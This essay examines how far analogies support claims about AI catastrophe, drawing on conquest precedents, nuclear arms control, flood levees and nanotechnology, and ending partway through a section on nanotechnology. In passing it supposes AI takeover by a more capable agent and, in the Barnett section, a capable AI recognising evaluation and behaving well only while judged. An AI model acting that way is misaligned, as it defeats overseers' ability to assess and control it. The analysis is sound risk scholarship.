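An argument from analogy can have a false conclusion even if both its premises are true. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain as morphine does, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed it. The analogy gave him a reason to run the tests, which supplied the proof. Nobody can safely run the decisive test for AI catastrophe, so people rely on the analogy much more than Schaumann did.

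### Which similarities count

Counting similarities is an obvious but unreliable way to judge an analogy. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they share any other, but there is no fixed way to count properties. For example, "both have military uses" could be one similarity between AI and nuclear technology, or a dozen. The person making the argument also chooses the list, and picks similarities to defend the analogy or differences to criticize it.

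A closer resemblance can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is some reason to think that Mars might have supported simple life. They are better evidence for life on Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, than for life there today. Mars today is more like Antarctica because it is colder, but cold hinders life.

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set out three requirements for an acceptable argument by analogy. The source and target must share observable features. In the source, those features must be causally related to the feature that is being inferred in the target. And the target must not be known to lack the source's essential properties or causal relations. Physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid. In Hesse's view, the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central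 to the theory of fluids.

These rules are slightly too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning as well. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth, yet it was a good argument. Whether a difference is essential also depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia entry, therefore proposes two conditions:

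- *Prior association*: in the source, there is a clear connection between the shared features and the feature that the argument carries over.
- *Potential for generalisation*: the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference would break it. A difference that would break it is a *critical disanalogy*.

By this standard, one cannot refute R4 just by pointing out that AI is software and a nuclear reactor is not. The difference matters only if it changes how much exposure AI has had, or whether the old kinds of countermeasure would work on it. Similarly, the fact that levees and AI companies both reassure the public does not strengthen the false-security argument. That argument works only if AI has something that, like a levee, prevents the small harms but not the large one.

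Another philosopher, John Norton, doubts that any general test for analogies will work. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha 2020) describes his view that each analogy gets its force from a particular fact about the two cases, rather than from a formal pattern. For example, Galileo saw points of light on the Moon just beyond the edge of the sunlit part and inferred that they were mountain tops. The inference was justified because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this view gives little guidance when nobody knows whether the two cases share such a fact. People who argue over analogies to AI usually disagree about whether they do.

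### Illustration, possibility, probability and policy

How much support an analogy needs depends on its purpose. Hernán Cortés's conquest of the Aztec Empire with a small force often comes up in discussions of superhuman AI, and people could use it in four ways.

If the story is only meant to illustrate, it has to help a listener picture how a small group might take control of a large society, but it doesn't have to be true. The mathematician Norbert Wiener used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice to explain how a machine might outrun its operators.

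An analogy can show that something is possible only if the past case really happened. Cortés did win against superior numbers, so superior numbers don't guarantee control. Applying this to AI also requires meeting Bartha's two conditions. An AI system would need some way to do what Cortés did when, for example, he recruited allies among the empire's discontented subjects, and no known difference between the cases should rule it out. One good case is enough, but it shows only that the danger deserves investigation. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes this sense of "plausible" from any degree of probability and warns against translating one into the other.

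To estimate a probability, we also need to know how many small expeditions attacked large empires and lost, and whether AI resembles the winners more than the losers. In Bayesian terms, an analogy is also rarely new evidence, since everyone in the debate already knew about Cortés, for example. But it can help someone choose the starting odds, which can matter more than the record itself, as the example of the 40 quiet years showed.

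Choosing a policy requires some idea of the probability of harm, as well as reason to believe that the measure would work on the target and that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. The fall of the Aztecs, for example, is not evidence about whether governments should license AI developers.

Many disputes about analogies arise because someone supports a modest use and then draws a conclusion that belongs to a more demanding one.

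### Do many precedents add up?

One essay from January 2026 lists thirteen ways a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) might go wrong and gives historical precedents for each. For the danger that a stronger party takes over, it cites Cortés, Pizarro's conquest of the Incas, the British colonisation of Australia, the Norman conquest, the East India Company and invasive species on islands. For the danger that people can't switch off a flawed system they depend on, it cites banks that are too big to fail and the ageing software that controls power grids. For goals that drift, it cites the Franciscan order, which began with a vow of radical poverty and within a few generations was entangled in property.

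The essay is a reply to people who dismiss such fears as fantasy because no superintelligence has ever existed. It works as a reply because each of these patterns has occurred somewhere. But it also concludes that superintelligence poses a significant risk of catastrophe, which is a claim about probability.

Whether several analogies pointing to the same conclusion make an argument stronger, as textbooks say they do, depends on how someone found them. Suppose history contains thousands of encounters between an established society and a more capable newcomer, and the newcomer took over in either 90% of them or 10%. A writer looking for 50 takeovers could find them in either case, so the list would barely help to tell the two rates apart. Ten encounters drawn at random would be far more informative. The probability that all ten ended in takeover would be 35% if the rate were 90%, and about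 1 in 10 billion if it were 10%.

The long list mainly rules out the view that takeovers almost never happen. Its variety also has some value, because a pattern that recurs among Normans, rabbits and trading companies is unlikely to depend on one local accident. But judging how reliably superior ability leads to takeover also requires cases in which it didn't. The essay includes a few of these, such as Napoleon, whom a coalition eventually defeated, and Julius Caesar, whom Roman senators assassinated. It treats both as examples of how hard it is to stop a superior strategist, although weaker parties stopped both men.

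The causes of a past success also need checking. According to the essay itself, Pizarro benefited from a civil war and from populations already weakened by disease. The more his success depended on those advantages, the weaker it is as evidence of what planning and coordination can achieve alone.

The most important gap is that the conquests all involved conquerors who arrived with a real advantage and with aims that conflicted with those of the inhabitants. These cases therefore support the claim that if a much more capable agent with conflicting aims appears, the weaker side may lose control. They are not evidence about whether developers will build such an agent, or whether its aims will conflict with theirs. The precedents for goals that drift are closer to that question, but they involve successive generations of people competing for position inside an institution, and it is unclear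 whether training an AI system works similarly.

The cases about dependence have a different limit. The internet's main system for routing traffic between networks dates from 1989 and has no built-in security, but operators keep patching it because switching it off would disconnect networks worldwide. Hospitals keep record software their doctors dislike for similar reasons. Both are good precedents for people keeping a system they know to be flawed, but the result so far has been decades of errors and repairs rather than a catastrophe.

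### Barnett's objection to AI risk analogies

Barnett (2024) goes further in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, arguing that most such comparisons convey "the false impression of a specific, credible model of AI" when nobody has one. In two of the ten examples Barnett quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell likens building advanced AI to inviting a superior alien species to serve us, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, likens AI to nuclear weapons.

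Barnett mainly objects that people choose comparisons for the feeling they evoke. On a podcast, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra passed on the idea that training an AI is like raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why the comparison is to a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. Comparing AI to either animal shows that an outcome is possible, but not which outcome to expect. Barnett would rather people argued directly from how AI systems work or, if they want a probability, collected all the relevant cases instead of only the frightening ones.

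In the online discussion of the essay, one critic replied that the golden retriever is the more selective choice, since humans have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. Barnett answered that people don't selectively breed chimpanzees on any scale, whereas developers do select AI systems for good behaviour during training. This exchange is much more useful than the original animal comparison because it identifies a cause. Selective breeding made dogs friendly, and AI training involves something like it. But there is at least one candidate for a critical disanalogy, which is that a dog can't work out that a breeder is judging it and behave well for the occasion, while a sufficiently capable AI system might.

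Other critics thought Barnett was asking for the impossible, because people can't reason about a machine that doesn't yet exist without starting from things that do. One reader saw Barnett's own forecast, in which AIs are "born directly into our society" and fill human-shaped roles, as a disguised comparison with children, and thought it worse than an open analogy because it is harder to challenge. Barnett replied that the passage was explicitly a picture and not an argument, and that the aim was never to ban analogies.

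Critics also objected that people should judge an analogy by its point, not by the thing it mentions. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and nobody complains that strings are made of different material. Some critics defended the alien comparison because using it amounts to admitting that we don't know what to expect, whereas a comparison with today's chatbots can make people overconfident that present patterns will continue. Barnett doubted that "alien" is so neutral, since it makes many people think of a Hollywood species bent on extermination.

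Barnett seems right about probability, and the critics seem right about explanation and possibility. One commenter sensibly proposed that anyone may offer an analogy, but that it should count as weak evidence, below a working model or a fair sample of past cases. The same rule applies to reassuring comparisons. Someone who says "AI is just another tool, like Google Maps" also predicts an outcome from a familiar object without showing that AI shares the cause of that outcome. Cotra objected that developers don't write an AI system's behaviour the way programmers wrote Google Maps to behave as it does.

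### Comparing technologies feature by feature

One way to limit this kind of selection is to choose the relevant features first and then check every case against them. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, does this for four technologies whose regulation people have proposed as a model for AI.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
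|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (as of the 1970s) |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer also explains why these features affected the results, as Bartha's first condition requires. Nuclear secrets leaked and nobody could take them back, so efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on things inspectors could track, such as fissile material and weapons tests. The US government tried to restrict strong encryption, which consists mostly of mathematics and code, but determined users obtained it anyway.

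The conclusions are conditional. If dangerous AI needs large resources and physical assets that governments can monitor, a system like the one for nuclear technology may suit it. If AI is dangerous but easy to obtain, genetic engineering is the better model, and if it poses little risk, the internet is. Vermeer advises caution about copying the approach to encryption. Because the analogies don't establish which kind of AI a government will face, it would need to find out how dangerous AI is, how easy it is to obtain, and whether it requires resources that can be monitored.

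Four cases are still very few. Nuclear technology and encryption differ in their barriers to entry and their physical assets, so comparing them can't show which difference made one harder to control than the other. Vermeer chose the cases mainly because influential people were already citing them. That is reasonable for checking those people's proposals, but it does not produce a representative sample of technologies.

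An argument about inspections needs a past technology to match AI only on the few features that make inspections work, so a longer list of features would not necessarily help. Such an argument can succeed even though, as *Analysis of key AI analogies* observes in examining seven popular comparisons, no precedent closely matches AI on the fifty or more dimensions that matter for governing it.

### The single nuclear history

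Writers on AI policy compare AI to nuclear weapons more than to any other technology. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses only this comparison and gives three reasons for choosing it: nuclear arms control dealt with dangers on an existential scale, it left the longest record of hostile superpowers building trust, and AI researchers already have intuitions about it. The long record is a good reason to study the case. Familiar intuitions make the argument easier to follow but no more likely to be true. A sceptic about AI would dispute that its dangers are on a comparable scale.

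*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some acknowledge the basic problem that this history happened only once. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but, according to Vermeer, only ten have ever acquired them, although dozens could have. Treaties may have prevented the spread, or most governments may never have wanted the weapons very much. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the treaties to find out, so the good outcome can support either explanation in R3, that precautions succeeded or that the danger was smaller than it looked.

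Researchers who study the same events reach different conclusions. Hatz describes three studies of secrecy in the early nuclear years. One found that a physicist's attempt to keep fission research quiet had at best limited success. Another concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, that AI companies shouldn't count on secrecy to give them time for safety work. A third argued that secrecy could damage deliberation and trust. The choice of episode also matters. A pessimist about AI treaties can cite 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy and the Soviet Union refused, seeing an attempt to preserve American dominance. An optimist can cite 1968, when the two countries backed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

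Critics often reject the whole comparison because AI is so different. It is software, private companies lead its development, and governments disagree about its risks. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points to how fast AI spreads, since a released model is easy to copy while fission needs rare materials. Hatz replies that the comparison is valuable even without close similarity because it provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches failed, and makes it possible to discuss ambitious proposals, since statesmen once took similar ones seriously.

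This is a fair defence of using analogies to illustrate a point or show that something is possible. The warnings about failure need more support, because a plan that failed in 1946 may have failed for reasons specific to that time. Hatz adds that it is useful to discover that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is true, but the evidence for it comes from studying AI, and the nuclear history only helps researchers decide what to examine.

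Proposals to track AI chips show how a comparison can remain useful despite a serious disanalogy. Inspectors can't monitor software as they monitor uranium, so some researchers suggest monitoring the advanced chips that developers need to train large models. Like uranium, chips are physical, and few companies can make them. But chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation. Controls on training also don't stop people from copying a trained model once someone has released it. Whether chip tracking would work therefore depends on facts about chips and models that can't be learned by studying uranium.

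### How metaphors shape policy without evidence

A comparison can influence policy even if it proves nothing. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI, including brain, alien, electricity and weapon. It describes how such comparisons influence which projects attract engineers and money, which academics study the effects, which problems reach politicians, which remedies seem natural, and how judges apply old laws.

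Some of these effects come from what a comparison leaves out. If lawmakers think of AI as a product, they will tend to rely on product safety law, which may miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system. Early public debate about nanotechnology drew heavily on asbestos and genetically modified crops, which offer very different lessons.

A metaphor's effect on opinion has limits. The Institute for Law & AI cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read the "beast" version were more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement, while those who read the "virus" version favoured measures similar to public health more than the other group did. But a majority of both groups favoured law enforcement, and the metaphor changed only the size of that majority.

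A copyright dispute over image generators shows how people can get past competing analogies. Artists who sued the makers described the software as a collage tool that stores compressed copies of their pictures. Others compared it to an inspector who measures every picture and keeps only the measurements, which would make infringement harder to establish. The two analogies suggest opposite verdicts, but they also differ on whether the model contains copies, which engineers can investigate by examining the model.

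## Flood defences that held until they failed

The false-security argument relies on levees more than on any other technology. Levees are its evidence that a danger can remain or grow while no disasters occur (F1), and that people prepare less when none have occurred (F2). Flood researchers call this pattern the *levee effect*. Flood defences tend to attract building and reduce preparation, so a flood that exceeds them does more damage. The effect occurs in some places, but writers on AI tend to state it more strongly than the early flood researchers did.

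### White, Kates and the passage that AI writers quote

The idea goes back to Gilbert White's doctoral thesis in geography, *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945). White argued that flood losses are "largely acts of man" because people keep building in the natural path of rivers. American governments usually considered only whether engineers could keep the water out for less than the damage would cost. White listed eight ways of adjusting to floods, including sturdier buildings, plans for moving goods out of the way, limits on land use, and insurance. Because the federal government paid for much of the protection and relief, people who settled on flood plains passed part of the cost to taxpayers, and White thought this encouraged more people to settle there.

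White was cautious about the levee effect. From what he called meagre evidence, he thought it possible that reservoirs and channel works would encourage enough new building to raise average yearly losses, unless governments also controlled land use. He did not extend this to levees, which "apparently do not cause major changes in land use in urban areas". He worried instead that once water goes over a levee, the loss is as large as it can be, whereas a flood that exceeds the capacity of a reservoir or an enlarged channel causes only partial loss.

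White even praised New Orleans as an example of wise adjustment to floods, because its citizens could carry on business behind a levee while the water stood high above the streets. He was writing about river floods, but the water in 2005 came from the lakes to the north and east.

White's later work gave the idea more support. He led a team that studied building on urban flood plains. According to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, the rush to build there continued even though the country had spent $4 billion to reduce flood danger in the 21 years since 1936. In an interview for *Water Resources People and Issues*, White also saw "some foundation" for the view that a town built up to the limit of its floodwall can suffer a worse tragedy when the wall breaks than it would have with less building.

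The geographer Robert Kates studied the psychological side by interviewing people in the flood-prone town of LaFollette, Tennessee, for a 1962 dissertation. William Riebsame Travis recounts in *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates* that several business owners had stocked sandbags right after a flood. They later got rid of the sand but kept the bags, and by the time of the interviews they weren't sure where the bags were.

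Writers on AI mostly know Kates from one quotation in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. It describes people on flood plains as "prisoners of their experience", who take the floods they have recently seen as the upper limit of the losses they need to worry about. The chapter credits these words to Kates, but the blog version credits them to the economist Howard Kunreuther and colleagues. The chapter is right, because *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) quotes the same words from Kates's dissertation. Its page numbers show that the quotation joins a remark on page 92 to others on page 140, though this doesn't distort the meaning. But Kates was describing how people reason from the floods they remember, and the quoted words are not about levees.

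For levees, Yudkowsky relies on a 1978 book by Ian Burton, Kates and White. He reports that dams and levees "apparently create a false sense of security", but then states without qualification that average yearly damage increases. White had raised this as a possibility in 1945. It is wrong as a general rule, because whether average damage rises depends on how much people build and how many floods the levee stops.

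### How protection can lead to more damage

The levee effect works in four steps:

1. A levee keeps out every flood up to a certain height, so years pass without water in the streets.
2. People stop preparing. Slovic and colleagues describe the same pattern with earthquakes, where sales of insurance jump after a quake and then fall steadily as memories fade. White expected that a national flood insurance scheme would have trouble keeping people paying in dry years.
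3. Developers put houses and shops on land that used to flood.
4. A flood too big for the levee arrives, or the levee breaks, and the water reaches more property and less prepared people than before.

Step 3 can happen without anyone making a mistake. Land that floods once a century is better to build on than land that floods every ten years, and White counted this more productive use among the benefits of flood protection. New building becomes a problem when the occupants don't know about the remaining risk, or when somebody else will pay for it. The false sense of security arises at step 2, so a study that measures only new buildings can't show whether anyone felt falsely secure.

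Some direct evidence supports step 2. Dillon and Tinsley, whose experiments at NASA found that people treat near misses as successes, also studied floods and hurricanes. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that both professional risk experts and members of the public took less protective action after experiencing a near miss.

An official map can have a similar effect without any wall. In the United States, insurance requirements and stricter building rules apply inside the "100-year floodplain", where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year. Building just outside the line is cheaper, and buyers may assume there is no danger there. NC State's *How We Classify Flood Risk* cites a national study that found that 24% of the country's developed land lies within 250 metres of that boundary. The map can't be responsible for all of this, since people like living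 near water and the flat land in steep country is often along streams.

### The break-even rule

Average yearly damage is the frequency of floods multiplied by the average damage per flood. Building a levee therefore raises average yearly damage only if

(damage per flood after ÷ damage per flood before) > (flood frequency before ÷ flood frequency after)

Flood defences leave a town worse off on average only if damage per flood grows by a larger factor than flood frequency falls. If floods become ten times rarer, each one has to do more than ten times as much damage.

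An invented town has two kinds of flood. A minor flood comes once in ten years on average and does $10 million of damage, and a great flood comes once in a hundred years and does $40 million. The average annual damage is $1 million from minor floods and $0.4 million from great floods, or $1.4 million in total. The town then builds a levee that stops all the minor floods and none of the great ones.

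| Situation | Damage in a great flood | Average yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| No levee | $40 million | $1.4 million |
| Levee, no new building | $40 million | $0.4 million |
| Levee, twice the property at risk | $80 million | $0.8 million |
| Levee, 3.5 times the property | $140 million | $1.4 million |
| Levee, five times the property | $200 million | $2 million |

The levee makes things worse on average only if the property at risk grows to more than 3.5 times what it would otherwise have been. (If people also stop preparing, each building suffers more damage, and the break-even point comes sooner.)

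A levee raises the average damage per flood as soon as it is finished, before anyone has built anything new, because it stops the small floods. With the levee, the town goes from eleven floods a century, averaging about $12.7 million each, to one that does $40 million of damage. The average has tripled, even though the levee has so far only reduced the damage. A report that floods have become more destructive since a levee went up is therefore not evidence that the levee did harm.

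The people behind the levee can't tell from experience which row of the table they are in. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of 30 years without a flood is 74%, whether the property at risk has stayed the same or grown fivefold. By the rule of three, they could conclude from those 30 years only that the risk is below about 10% a year. This is a clear case of F1, in which the danger grows each year while no disaster occurs.

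Average yearly damage doesn't include the benefit of using new buildings in dry years, which favours the levee. It also doesn't show whether a town can recover from a flood. A town that can recover from a $10 million flood every decade might never recover from a single $200 million flood, even if the larger flood is rare enough to cause less damage per year on average.

### What happened behind American levees

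The best national measurement comes from *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which uses about 70 years of land-cover maps to compare urban growth before and after each of thousands of American levee systems was built. Urban expansion was 62% faster in the protected floodplains after the levees were built and 29% faster in the surrounding counties over the same years, so something besides levees was also speeding up growth. Relative to the counties, the floodplains sped up by about 26% (1.62 ÷ 1.29).

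Ding and colleagues interpret this as a clear change in how people saw the risk, but they inferred those beliefs from measurements of land. People might have built more because the land was safer. Officials might also have put levees where developers already planned to build, and comparison with the whole county would not remove that bias. The background article *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* reports other limits. Some counties grew more slowly after getting a levee, some of the data are patchy, and the study's definition of the levee effect includes urban growth but not the flood risk that comes with it.

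Their most interesting result is that the effect weakened over time and then reversed from the late 1970s, which they attribute to laws restricting construction on floodplains. The timing fits, though other things also changed in those decades. If they are right, governments can counteract the levee effect, much as NASA managers could get their staff to notice near misses.

A 62% increase in the rate of growth is also far below the break-even point in the example. Suppose the built-up area on a floodplain would have grown by 50% over some period without a levee. If it grows 62% faster, it expands by 81%, which leaves about 1.2 times as much property at risk as there would have been. The break-even point for the invented town was 3.5 times as much. Real towns differ, and a levee that stops fewer floods has a lower break-even point, but this much extra growth would not usually make a good levee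 harmful.

A national average can hide places where development behind a levee added more risk than the levee removed. In UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*, the geologist Nicholas Pinter says a levee makes sense in downtown Sacramento, which was already dense and valuable. Natomas, another part of the city, was largely undeveloped floodplain until a levee was built and developers put up billions of dollars' worth of construction behind it. Pinter says most flood researchers would call that a mistake. On empty land, almost any development multiplies the property at risk many times over, which can easily outweigh the levee's protection.

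Pinter's team also modelled floods of four sizes in the Sny Island levee district on the Mississippi, with and without the levees, and allowed for levees failing. The levees prevented about $51 million of damage a year, mostly to farming. Yet for up to a third of the homes and 22% of the commercial buildings behind them, the risk of flood damage was higher with the levees than without, because a failing levee releases water catastrophically. Complacency and new construction can't explain the higher risk, since the model compared the same buildings with and without a levee.

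The levees also made flooding worse for some neighbours, raising the water at Hannibal, Missouri, by up to eight feet in the model. White had noticed the same problem decades earlier on the Illinois and Yazoo rivers, where rival levee districts had narrowed the channel and raised flood crests by several feet. The Sny Island levees reduced total damage inside the district but increased the risk to a large minority of its buildings and to people outside it. Quoting only one of these results can make the levees look like a success or a disaster.

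### New Orleans from 1965 to 2005

In 1965 Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of New Orleans, and Congress authorised a new system of hurricane defences. The Army Corps of Engineers was still working on it when Hurricane Katrina arrived 40 years later.

The Corps organised the official inquiry, the Interagency Performance Evaluation Task Force (IPET). NAE/NRC's *The IPET Draft Final Report*, a review by two bodies of the US national academies, summarises and criticises the inquiry's draft final report, which runs to some 7,500 pages. IPET found that the defences "did not perform as a system". The Corps had built them piecemeal, leaving them in a state of "continuous incompleteness", and sinking ground had affected the height and stability of the levees. Katrina was an unusually large storm and produced the highest surge yet measured in North America. It pushed water through Lake Borgne and Lake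 Pontchartrain and into the city's canals.

Most of the major breaches happened because the surge went over the top of a levee or wall and then eroded it. In these places the storm was too big for the defences, and earlier years of lower water had no bearing on what would happen. Four other breaches happened because the foundations gave way, which IPET blamed on the design. Some of these walls failed while the water was still below the level they were designed to withstand.

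The four foundation failures better illustrate a misleading record. Like the bridge that had carried only vans, these walls had never been under a load heavy enough to expose their weakness, and the first water high enough to do so also flooded the city. In forty years, the walls had had very little exposure in the sense that R2 requires.

Engineers had other ways to find the flaw, such as testing the soil and checking the calculations. A panel from the American Society of Civil Engineers praised the Corps for admitting that its designs had been inadequate for extreme hurricanes, but pointed out that engineers routinely have to design for such conditions. Still, judging foundations is hard even for specialists. IPET thought one mechanism was a key factor in all four failures, while other researchers proposed different ones. The academies' committee had called IPET's explanation of the 17th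 Street Canal breach plausible but "not fully convincing".

Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests how overconfident geotechnical engineers can be. Seven internationally known engineers each estimated how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed, and gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

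New Orleans is therefore strong evidence for F1. It is weaker evidence for F2, because IPET investigated why the walls broke, not how residents and officials had judged the risk. Governments did very little about the 2001 forecast of a flood like Katrina's, but the city's clean record may not have been the reason. Better defences were expensive, and politicians often put off expensive things they know they ought to do.

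Flood defences can also decay unnoticed during years without a disaster. Two dams built in the 1970s above the Libyan city of Derna collapsed during Storm Daniel in September 2023, and the flood killed thousands of people. The year before, the Libyan hydrologist Abdelwanees Ashoor had warned that the dams needed maintenance and that a large flood would be catastrophic. Unlike some walls in New Orleans, which were too weak from the start, the dams at Derna probably became more dangerous through neglect in such years. However, the rain was so extreme that dams in good repair might also have failed.

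### How much of this applies to AI

Hydrologists had records of rivers and storms, and engineers knew roughly how high the walls were, so they could estimate the danger of a flood. These estimates could be poor. Travis recounts that in LaFollette, Kates found one estimate of the thousand-year flood that was about one and a half times another source's figure for the largest probable flood. But nobody doubted that great floods occur or that they can overtop walls.

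For AI, nobody has a comparable series of small, medium and large losses of control from which to estimate how often a very large one would occur, and nobody knows how capable a system must be before people can't control it. The sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study ended with estimates of the risk more than a hundredfold apart. The levee cases therefore can't establish F3, the premise that AI poses a large danger despite its clean record.

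Specialists predicted the floods in New Orleans and Derna, and some specialists are warning about AI, but the similarity is only partial. The flood specialists were applying well-tested theory to a kind of event that had happened many times, so their warnings deserved more trust than a warning about something entirely new. These two examples also leave out any floods that experts predicted but that never came.

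One psychological finding may transfer to AI better than the flood statistics, because it concerns how people handle incomplete lists of dangers. Slovic and colleagues showed students a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. Some saw the full diagram, and others saw versions with about half of the main causes missing. All of them estimated the share of failures that fell under "all other problems". Students who saw the full diagram put it at about 8%. For one of the shortened diagrams, the estimate should have risen to about 47% to cover the missing causes, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics did almost as badly.

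Any list of the ways a new technology can fail is likely to be incomplete, and people who work through one may feel safer than they should. This is a reason to make more allowance for unlisted failures, though it doesn't show how serious they would be.

If anything in AI works like a levee, it is probably AI safety measures. If they make everyday failures rarer, people might give AI systems more important work, just as property developers built on land that levees had made drier. Three philosophers have developed this idea much further.

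### The doomed rock climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that if AI does threaten humanity, making it safer may increase the danger. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she will climb higher, but she will still fall, and a fall from higher up could kill her. It would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has the same four premises:

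- *Certain failure*: a serious AI failure will occur at some point. They suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- *Getting worse*: the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
- *Comparison*: safety measures mean that AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
- *Common decency*: people shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

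It follows that people shouldn't provide AI safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and invite anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. They exempt most ordinary precautions. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, differs from the chalk because it doesn't help scalpels become more dangerous.

A levee makes floods rarer, and that benefit can outweigh the greater damage when one does come. The certain-failure premise rules out this benefit, because safety measures would then only postpone the disaster. Cappelen and colleagues therefore need reasons to think that safety will never be good enough, and they give three. First, every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices, which limits how reliable it can get. Second, near-perfect safety takes fine control, like hitting the centre of a dartboard, whereas almost any careless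 use of great power does damage. Third, if AI's power to protect and its power to harm grow together, chance fluctuations will eventually put harm ahead when both are enormous.

These reasons make eventual failure certain only if the annual risk stays above some minimum greater than zero forever. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of failure over a century and approaches certainty after that. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance of failure is about 2%, however long the period. The philosophers mostly assert, rather than demonstrate, that human fallibility keeps the risk above such a minimum, and the question remains open.

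The argument against preventing an early, limited failure can hold even if the later catastrophe is uncertain. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 160 million lives, far more than the 10,000 deaths that would count as an early failure. If the early failure really would save humanity from the later risk, preventing it would increase expected deaths.

The argument then depends on whether the early failure ends the danger. The climber's fall ends her climb, but AI companies might well carry on after a disaster. The philosophers illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack the much bigger one on the town, but one should clearly still save it. Comparing first failures is misleading when the later ones will happen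 anyway.

They reply that the later ones may not happen anyway, since destroying the village might, for example, lead the town to improve its safety measures. But if better safety measures can protect the town, the case against providing them is much weaker. A more consistent reply would be that an early disaster might persuade people to stop building more powerful AI altogether. That is possible, but Kates's research gives some reason for doubt. The people of LaFollette had been through a flood and still lost track of their sandbags. If people treat the disasters they have experienced as the largest that can happen, a limited AI failure might teach them to prepare only for failures of that size.

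The philosophers concede that some safety measures also reduce the harm when a failure comes. If someone fixes handles to the rock face, the climber will get higher, but she can grab them to slow herself when she slips. She may then be hurt less despite falling from a greater height, and the getting-worse premise no longer holds. They think that fallible people and devices will limit this protection too, especially against a final catastrophe. Even so, the argument doesn't count against AI safety in general, only against measures that make a system seem safe enough to expand without reducing the harm it could do.

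Their suggested mechanism is close to the levee effect. If AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which will speed up the development of dangerous systems. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they offer no measurements, and nobody can apply the break-even rule to AI without estimating how much safety work speeds up development and how much risk it removes. Ding and colleagues had thousands of levees to compare and still could not cleanly separate the effect of the levees from other factors. In their data, construction behind American levees seems to have slowed once governments restricted it, which suggests a remedy that doesn't involve withholding protection.

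## Nanotechnology: a predicted disaster that has not happened

People who think fears about AI are exaggerated often cite nanotechnology. Around 2000, serious people warned that it might destroy all life on Earth, but the products that reached shops were better sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers. R1 therefore holds, because people predicted a disaster and none happened. The problem is with R2, the premise about exposure, because nobody has built the kind of nanotechnology that people feared, which has little in common with the kind used in these products.

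### Assemblers and grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the *assembler*, a robot the size of a bacterium that would build things by joining individual molecules. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. An assembler would hold reactive molecules in position so that they joined where the designer wanted. Drexler thought assemblers could make almost anything without pollution and might eventually give people something close to immortality.

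According to Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, Drexler's most persuasive argument came from biology. Living cells already contain molecular machines such as ribosomes, which build proteins one amino acid at a time from genetic instructions. Drexler reasoned that if evolution could produce such machines with soft materials and no plan, engineers with better materials should be able to do more.

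One tiny robot would take far too long to make anything large, so early proposals had these robots, called assemblers, copy themselves until there were enough of them. The fear of grey goo is that the copying might not stop. An Institute of Physics press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), lists what a runaway machine would need: complete instructions for building itself, equipment for turning living matter into parts, a way of moving around, and no built-in limit.

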